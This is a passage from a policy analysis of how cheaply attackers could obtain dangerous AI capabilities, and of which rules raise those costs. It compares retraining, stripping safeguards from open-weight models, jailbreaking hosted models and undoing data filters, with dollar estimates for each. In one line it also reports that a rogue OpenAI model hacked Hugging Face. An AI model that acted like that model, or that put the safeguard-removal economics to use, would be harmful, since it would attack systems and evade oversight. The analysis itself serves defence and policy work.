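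Small training runs may also benefit less than large ones from better algorithms. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued, it would need over 20,000 times less at 10²³ FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. An average drawn from large models could therefore overstate the gains for a small budget. Ho and colleagues (2024) warn that their results are not compelling evidence that anyone can train a very small model to match a much larger one.

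### Chip prices

Cheaper chips add to the savings from better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, an improvement of 1.4 times a year. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the cost of repeating AlphaFold 2's training fell from $1 million in 2021 to as little as $50,000 in 2026, which implies a faster improvement of 1.8 times a year.

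The costs of real projects reflect both kinds of saving. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of that, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both examples predate the period MIRI studied and are closer to the low estimate than to the high one.

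Chip rental prices can also rise for a time, as they did for the H100 in 2026, by 35%. The long-term decline comes from new generations of chips that provide more computing power per dollar, and a shortage can hide that trend for a year or more.

### From a yearly factor to a date

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, an analyst can calculate when it will reach a given budget:

years = ln(cost now ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

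Suppose a model's final training run costs $30 million, a little less than repeating GPT-4's computation would cost at late-2026 hardware rental prices. That cost has to fall 300-fold before someone with $100,000 can afford the run. If it falls by a factor of three each year, this takes ln(300) ÷ ln(3), or 5.2 years.

| Budget for computing | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
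| $1 million (the criminal group) | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| $100,000 | 5.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| $1,000 (the individual) | 9.4 years | 5.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |

These times assume constant chip prices. If chips also improve by 1.4 times a year, the 5.2 years falls to 3.9. If rents instead rise 35% a year, it grows to 7.1. At the rate of 60 times a year, chip prices hardly matter, since the same changes would only move the 1.4 years to 1.3 or 1.5.

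The formula assumes that progress continues at a steady rate, which isn't guaranteed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress in AI capabilities will slow, continue or accelerate sharply between now and 2030. An analyst should rely less on the calculated date the further away it is.

The formula also covers only computing, which accounted for $24.6 million of the $34 million budget for a model like DeepSeek V3. If the cost of computing fell sixfold each year, it would be less than $700,000 after two years, but salaries and data would keep the total above $10 million. The first row of the table therefore shows when the criminal group could afford to rent the chips, which is much earlier than when it could afford the whole project.

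### How soon open-weight models catch up

Open-weight models reach a given capability much sooner than any of these dates. Since January 2026, the best ones have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

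How far open-weight models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, so a lag measured at four months could really be about eight. Private tests are biased in the other direction, though, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

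When closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model can also be only a few months behind them and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

Over a longer period, open models' lag behind closed ones seems to have shrunk. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the general lag at less than a year and said it had shortened over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that customers pay Anthropic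 for.

### Which comes first

Suppose a company reaches a new capability today with a $30 million training run, and an open-weight model matches it in four months. Repeating the training would by then cost $21 million if costs fall by a factor of three a year, or $7.7 million if they fall by a factor of 60. If the lag is eight months instead, the figures are $14 million and $2 million. The criminal group couldn't afford even the lowest of these, and would have no reason to pay it when it could download a model that does the same job.

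The difference is larger for a frontier capability. The final training run for Grok 4 would cost about $726 million at late-2026 rents. If that cost fell sixfold each year, it would take 3.7 years to reach $1 million.

As long as open releases continue at this pace, a downloadable model will arrive before retraining becomes affordable to anyone but a state. This holds at both ends of the range of efficiency estimates, but it assumes that open models lag in the particular harmful capability by about as much as they lag in general. Kimi K3, for example, never gained full control of the target in the test of browser exploits. The lag for a capability like that is unknown until an open-weight model passes the test.

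Reversing the calculation shows how long the lag would have to be for a group with $1 million of computing to build the $30 million model before an open release. If training gets six times cheaper each year, the lag would have to be almost two years. If it gets 60 times cheaper, ten months would be enough, which is no longer than the upper end of UK AISI's range for most of 2025. So if MIRI's fastest estimate is right, it is less certain than it looks that the open release would come first, although the group would still need staff and data.

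### When building could become the cheaper route

**If every developer stopped publishing open-weight models tomorrow**, the existing ones would stay in circulation, and an actor could train the best of them further instead of starting from scratch. The further training for Singapore's SEA-LION took a little over 1% of the chip-hours that Meta had used to train the underlying model. This advantage would shrink over the years as hosted models moved further ahead of the last open release. Eventually, an actor who wanted a private model with newer capabilities would have to build one from scratch, on roughly the schedule in the table above.

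This outcome requires almost every capable developer to stop releasing open models. If nine out of ten stopped and the tenth kept releasing models near the frontier, attackers would lose very little. More likely, some developers will keep their largest models private and publish smaller ones. The lag between closed and open models would then grow for the hardest tasks and stay short for the rest.

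If open releases ended, jailbreaking a hosted model would be the main route to the newest capabilities until attackers could afford to train their own models. The safeguards of hosted models would become more valuable, because attackers who failed to get past them would have no cheap alternative.

An open-weight model may match a hosted one in general ability but lack hazardous knowledge because it was filtered out of the training data. Filtering seems to work best against complex harms such as weapons development, and Bengio and colleagues agree. Open-weight models could therefore lag hosted ones in weapons knowledge by much more than four months, even if the general lag stayed the same.

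Even if a filter is hard to undo, training a new model may still cost more than altering an existing one. Whoever trains the new model also needs the material that the filter removed, and has to pay for general training as well. In the study by Maiwald and colleagues, training the largest protein model from scratch cost 230 to 400 times as much as undoing its filter. Undoing the filter would have to become hundreds of times more expensive before training from scratch was cheaper. Falling training costs might not close that gap, since many methods that make training more efficient should also make it cheaper to restore the missing knowledge.

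A filtered model does push some actors back towards hosted models, which may still contain the knowledge behind their safeguards.

Building a model is already affordable when **the capability is narrow**. Repeating AlphaFold 2's training costs about $50,000 in computing, against $30 million in the example above. If the estimates for language models also applied to biology, which nobody has shown, that cost would fall to $1,000 in 3.6 years if it dropped threefold each year, or in 2.2 years if it dropped sixfold. An actor would still download a suitable model if one were available, so building is cheaper mainly when developers have withheld the model or nobody has made one.

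Narrow tasks can also have a performance ceiling, above which a better model is no more useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once the leading developers reach a ceiling, others catch up. If a small model can reach the ceiling on a harmful task, cheaper training will eventually give developers with small budgets the full capability, whatever the leading companies do.

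### What coding agents change

As computing gets cheaper, salaries become a larger part of the cost of building a model, and coding agents could reduce them. If agents let three people do the work of the 30 in the V3-class budget, salaries would fall from $7.5 million to $750,000 and the total from $34 million to $27 million, a saving of 20%. (The figure of three people is invented, and the calculation leaves out the agents' fees.) After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the same agents would cut the total from about $10 million to $3.4 million, a saving of two thirds.

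Even then, the project would cost more than three times the criminal group's budget. Data would account for $2 million of the cost, and agents might not be able to reduce that amount.

The evidence so far supports only part of this assumption. In ReproBAIT, agents rebuilt a simple biological tool for tens of dollars but failed with the most complex one, and no comparable test covers the pretraining of a large language model. In a 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in capabilities and projected that, by October 2028, leading models might complete tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with an uncertainty range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Seventeen weeks is about a third of the person-year that Boltz-1 took, so such agents could do a large part of the work on a specialised biological model, but a much smaller part of a project that occupies 30 people for a year.

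Teams that use agents still have to pay for experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A team therefore has to pay for a large run to find out whether a method works, even if agents make its programming cheap. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review of past research which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A small group with excellent agents would still depend on methods that richer developers had discovered and published.

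Agents also reduce the labour needed to bypass an existing model's safeguards. Removing a model's refusals already takes almost no labour, and AISI has automated the search for jailbreaks. Agents can save more labour in building a model, so they should narrow the difference in cost. But builders must still pay for computing and data, and an actor who alters an existing model avoids most of both expenses. For a general-purpose model, the order of the routes by cost therefore stays the same.

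The effect matters more in practice for a specialised biological model. Without the $250,000 of labour, the $400,000 project described earlier would cost $150,000. That is still far beyond an individual with $1,000, but many more small groups could afford it.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training doesn't only help people with small budgets. Pilz and colleagues describe the relationship between money and performance in two steps:

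p = f_a(f_h(i))

An investment i buys an amount of compute that depends on chip prices (f_h). The compute produces a level of performance p that depends on the quality of the algorithms (f_a). When chips or algorithms improve, fewer dollars buy the same performance, so more people can reach it. The paper calls this the access effect. The same dollars also buy higher performance, which it calls the performance effect.

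Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on computing and a criminal group spends $1 million. If methods become six times as efficient, the group can do what used to cost $6 million and the company can do what used to cost $6 billion, so the company still has a thousand times as much to work with. As efficiency improves, the company reaches each new capability first, followed by medium-sized developers and then individuals.

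This simple version assumes that every developer's spending stays constant and that all developers get the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest ones, and leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Followers who have to rediscover such methods will fall further behind than the efficiency estimates imply.

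The model also assumes that people can use only what they train themselves. Open releases make that assumption false, because once a leading developer publishes its weights, everyone else can immediately use the system it paid to train.

The argument is partly encouraging for defenders, because dangerous capabilities should appear first at a few large companies, which can test for them and warn others before they spread. These companies can also use their stronger models defensively, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues therefore consider the period after a capability is discovered and before it spreads critical, and want companies to share their findings with governments early.

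If attackers had to train their own models, defenders would have years between a capability first appearing and attackers obtaining it. Open releases shorten that lag to roughly four to eight months. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need six months to find a class of flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. They would finish two months early if the lag were eight months, but systems would be exposed for two months if it were four. If testing misses the capability at first, defenders start later and have even less time.

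A lead in performance also helps only where a better model can undo the harm done with a worse one. That is plausible for software, but Pilz and colleagues doubt it for biology, where even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defenders in biology may have to use the time their lead gives them to control laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

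## Which rules raise the cost of which route

A rule raises an attacker's costs only if it affects the cheapest route the attacker could take. Most AI rules affect attackers only indirectly, because they bind companies that develop and release models lawfully. A criminal group won't file a safety report, but if these companies have to file them, the group may find fewer dangerous models to download.

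| Rule | Route it makes more expensive | Whom it hinders most | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Pretraining a large general-purpose model | Companies that obey the law | The same companies |
| Withholding weights | Safeguard removal | Individuals and criminal groups | People who need a private copy |
| Duties on companies that run models for customers | Using the largest open-weight models | Individuals | Customers with confidential data |
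| Identity checks | Jailbreaking hosted models, using restricted biological models | Individuals | Users without a recognised employer |
| Limits on hazardous datasets | Building a biological model, undoing a filter | Individuals and criminal groups | Biologists |
| DNA synthesis screening | Every route, if the harm requires ordering DNA | Anyone without their own means of making DNA | DNA suppliers and their customers |

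### What compute thresholds cover

Regulators can't list everything a general-purpose model might do, so they often use training compute to decide which models a law covers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and that developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for capability.

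The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could significantly affect the whole EU market. The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

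| Threshold | Main duties | Chip rental to reach it | Example above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | $205,000 | DeepSeek V3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | $20.5 million | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | Safety disclosures, incident reports | $205 million | Grok 4 |

The rental costs assume H100s at $2.95 an hour, running at 40% of their full speed. The individual's $1,000 buys about 1/200 of the compute at the lowest threshold. The criminal group could cross that threshold, but a group that trains a model in secret has no reason to send anyone its documentation, and neither does a state that trains one for its own army.

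Thresholds therefore do little to stop hostile pretraining. They mainly affect lawful developers, whose models an attacker might otherwise steal, download or jailbreak. For example, the EU's security duty makes it harder to steal the weights of a leading hosted model.

Export controls on chips can raise the cost of pretraining for a hostile state. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. He also wants action against smuggling and large-scale distillation, which lets a developer get more from the chips it has. DeepSeek's V3 suggests that such controls slow a determined state without stopping it.

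V3 also shows how a threshold can miss an important model. It matched some of the best hosted models of 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As training methods improve, more models this capable will fall below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it must adjust the threshold when technology changes. Developers of models above the threshold can argue that their model isn't dangerous enough to be classified as a systemic risk.

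### Why altered and specialised models escape

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, that threshold is about 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.3 million, whereas Volkov removed the model's refusals for less than $2.50.

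A modifier who doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it uses a fixed compute threshold. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Even the lower threshold equals about $68,000 of chip time, about 27,000 times what Volkov spent.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To cover the safeguard removals that Feng and colleagues timed, it would have to be around 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one chip can perform in less than two hours. A threshold that low would also cover a hospital that spends an afternoon adapting a model to its own records. Singapore's SEA-LION project used 76,000 chip-hours for a harmless purpose, so the amount of compute is almost useless for judging whether an alteration is dangerous.

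The Commission set a high threshold for regulating people who modify models so that ordinary fine-tuners would not be covered, and modifiers who exceed it have to document only their changes. After a consultation, it also raised the proposed threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, because the smaller models on its list of examples came from academics and non-profits.

Specialised biological models fall outside the rules for a different reason. The Commission gives the example of a model that simulates weather or physical systems, which is excluded even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. By the same reasoning, a model that only predicts protein structures is excluded too. Most specialised biological models would fall below the compute threshold anyway. The $50,000 estimate for repeating AlphaFold 2's training corresponds to about 2.4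 × 10²² FLOP, and Maiwald and colleagues undid a filter with less than a thousandth of that compute. A rule meant to cover these models would have to depend on their capabilities or training data.

### Testing a model before publishing its weights

A regulator who wants to make safeguard removal more expensive has to act before the developer publishes the weights. The useful test measures what the model could do after an attacker removed its safeguards and trained it further, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Tech Against Terrorism has called for developers to test how well refusals withstand removal before an open release. The results would be worth knowing, but removing refusals has cost so little in the past that it is more informative to measure the abilities that remain.

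The test raises an attacker's costs only if a bad result leads the developer to filter the training data, keep the model hosted or delay the release. OpenAI assumed its adversary had $1 million of computing. Matching that amount would add about 0.1% to the cost of Grok 4's final training run, but 12% to the cost of V3's. The test would burden small developers most, which is a reason to exempt weaker models.

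The EU requires adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. A US executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to adopt a voluntary review of models before release. Righetti and colleagues note that more than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before open releases, but that developers ran them for fewer than 2.5% of biological models.

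Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calls this "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he expects long waits for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he says won't adopt the same limits.

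The length of the queue depends on how many models need testing. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's trend implies a total of around 30 models by the start of 2027, which a well-staffed agency could probably manage. Sacks's point about China is harder to answer, because an attacker anywhere can download an untested Chinese model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would also be at risk.

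If only one developer withholds a model, attackers use the next best one. Without Kimi K3, for example, they could have used GLM-5.2, which on average reached step 11 of the simulated network attack, compared with step 17 for K3. Withholding K3 would have denied them those six steps until another developer published a model with equal cyber abilities, which would have taken months rather than years.

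A developer can also stage a release, first offering the model as a hosted service and publishing the weights later if no serious problem appears. Researchers and companies that need a private copy have to wait. In the meantime an attacker has to jailbreak the model, and the developer can see some of the attempts.

### The dispute over open releases

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported 77 signatories, and the number passed 270 by 3 August. The signatories include Google and OpenAI, which sell access to hosted models, and many companies that sell chips or run open-weight models for customers.

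Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. It also argues that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse.

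But the signatories think prohibition is the wrong response. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories therefore want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

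Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

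He disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

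Irreversibility is a reason for caution even without certainty about who benefits more. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that an open release has "no undo button". They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since people might discover only after a model's release that it had crossed a dangerous threshold. They propose that each model's degree of openness depend on evidence that its developer can manage the risks, and they want developers to share more capable models openly when that evidence exists.

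The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. The signatories support rigorous evaluation, Amodei opposes a ban, and both want targeted measures against the theft of closed models' capabilities. They differ over when to act. A company can wait until a hosted model has demonstrably caused harm and then change it, but by the time an open-weight model has done so, copies are already in circulation and the only remaining option is to defend against them.

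The signatories have the stronger case in cybersecurity. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict security work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Amodei's argument is more convincing in biology, where a better model may not produce a cure in time. A single rule for all open-weight models would work badly in one of these fields.

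AsiaOne also reports that US lawmakers responded to the attack by proposing a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's. The rule would raise the cost of misusing hosted models and might make downloaded ones more attractive.

### Duties on platforms and hosting companies

After a model is released, regulators can still act on the websites that distribute altered versions and the companies that run those versions for customers, but few existing rules target either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to deal with reports of illegal content, but a model that never refuses a request is not usually illegal in itself. The AI Act defines a model's provider as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, so a website that only stores someone else's altered model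 is not its provider.

Developers can forbid misuse in a model's licence, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

A duty to remove altered models from distribution sites would mainly hinder casual users. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one method. If it removed 99% of them, more than 60 would remain, and an offender needs only one. People could also share copies privately or repeat the alteration, which took the Financial Times less than ten minutes.

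A duty on companies that run models could have more effect, at least for the largest models. Tech Against Terrorism has proposed extending obligations along the supply chain to include these companies. They might have to filter requests, check customers' identities or refuse to run altered models. To avoid such checks when using K3, an offender would have to rent private hardware. If a long attempt took ten hours, this would raise its cost from about $46 to $710.

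The individual's $1,000 would then pay for one attempt instead of 21. The criminal group could still afford about 1,400 attempts. The duty would not affect a state with its own chips or anyone who runs a small model at home.

Legitimate customers would lose some of the privacy that leads them to choose open-weight models. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya lists analysing sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses of these models. It also warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not affect most of these customers.

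### Managed access

Managed access means a developer lets people use a risky capability only after checking who they are and, often, what they want it for. It raises the cost of jailbreaking a hosted model because a banned attacker needs a new verified identity as well as a new account. Suppose that identity costs $500 (an invented figure) plus half an hour of work at $150 an hour. An attacker banned every week would pay $29,900 a year to get back in, compared with $4,940 for a $20 account and the same amount of work each time.

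A single ban would cost the individual more than half of their budget. A year of weekly bans and monthly jailbreaks would cost the criminal group $42,500, about 4% of its $1 million budget. Stolen API keys reduce the effect because their owners have already passed the check.

A check on users can expand legitimate users' access as well as restrict it. If Hugging Face's security staff had been able to prove who they were and get a hosted model without the usual cyber restrictions, they might not have needed an open-weight one. People without a well-known employer may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

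*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts specialised biological models into four levels of risk. Only those at the lowest level would be published without restrictions. Users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks at higher levels. A developer that keeps a tool on its own servers could use less strict checks than one that hands over the weights, because it can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

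Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. Hosting helps researchers who lack the hardware to run a tool. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing for developers who manage access, and want platforms to apply clear criteria that don't exclude legitimate researchers in unusual circumstances.

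One suggestion is that a developer can sometimes publish the code and training data but withhold the weights, if the computing needed to retrain the model is prohibitively expensive. Retraining rarely stays that expensive for long. Repeating AlphaFold 2's training costs $50,000, which deters an individual but not a criminal group. Withholding the data as well offers better protection, as long as the data isn't available elsewhere.

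General-purpose models could also undermine managed access to biological models by helping someone rebuild or alter the restricted models. Righetti and colleagues want developers of coding agents to test whether their agents provide this kind of help and to reserve the riskiest kinds for verified users. Such safeguards would have to distinguish harmful modifications from biologists' routine programming. They also would not cover agents with open weights.

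### Controls outside the model

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Righetti and colleagues call for governments to require this screening, and for similar oversight of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. They argue that coding agents will find these physical checks harder to bypass than a model's safeguards.

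Unlike a rule about models, DNA screening affects every attacker who needs DNA, whichever model they use, so the cost of evading it is added to that of the cheapest route. Suppose an attacker could use either a biological model that costs $79 to alter or a hosted model that costs $1,050 to jailbreak, and that evading screening costs $20,000. (The $20,000 figure is invented, as is the assumption that either model would do.) The cheapest total is $20,079, which would stay the same if the jailbreak became ten times as expensive, because the attacker would use the biological model, but would rise to $40,079 if the cost of evading screening doubled.

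The advantage disappears if the attacker can find a supplier that doesn't screen, so a voluntary scheme offers much less protection than a mandatory one. Screening can also miss dangerous sequences. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* that examined whether AI tools could disguise sequences from screening systems. The study's researchers restricted access to some of their data and tools because others could misuse them. Righetti and colleagues think AI could also improve screening by recognising new designs that current systems overlook. Legitimate laboratories would face identity checks and occasional delays to their orders.

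Limits on hazardous datasets apply earlier, to anyone who wants to build a biological model or restore what a filter removed. Righetti and colleagues cite a proposal by Bloomfield and others for graded "Biosecurity Data Levels", under which researchers would need an accredited identity and approval for their intended use to obtain certain new datasets. If such a check covered the 10,000 laboratory measurements in the earlier example, an attacker would have to steal them or spend $500,000 producing them.

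These limits can't recover data that is already public, including much of what protein models are trained on. They also slow research on vaccines and treatments, so regulators would have to keep the list of restricted data short. Righetti and colleagues single out new data on variants of viruses from families likely to cause pandemics.

A cyberattack needs no physical materials, so cybersecurity has no equivalent of the DNA order. The nearest outside control is to fix software flaws and limit what an intruder can reach. Any organisation can do this without knowing which model an attacker will use, but every organisation with a network to defend has to bear the cost.
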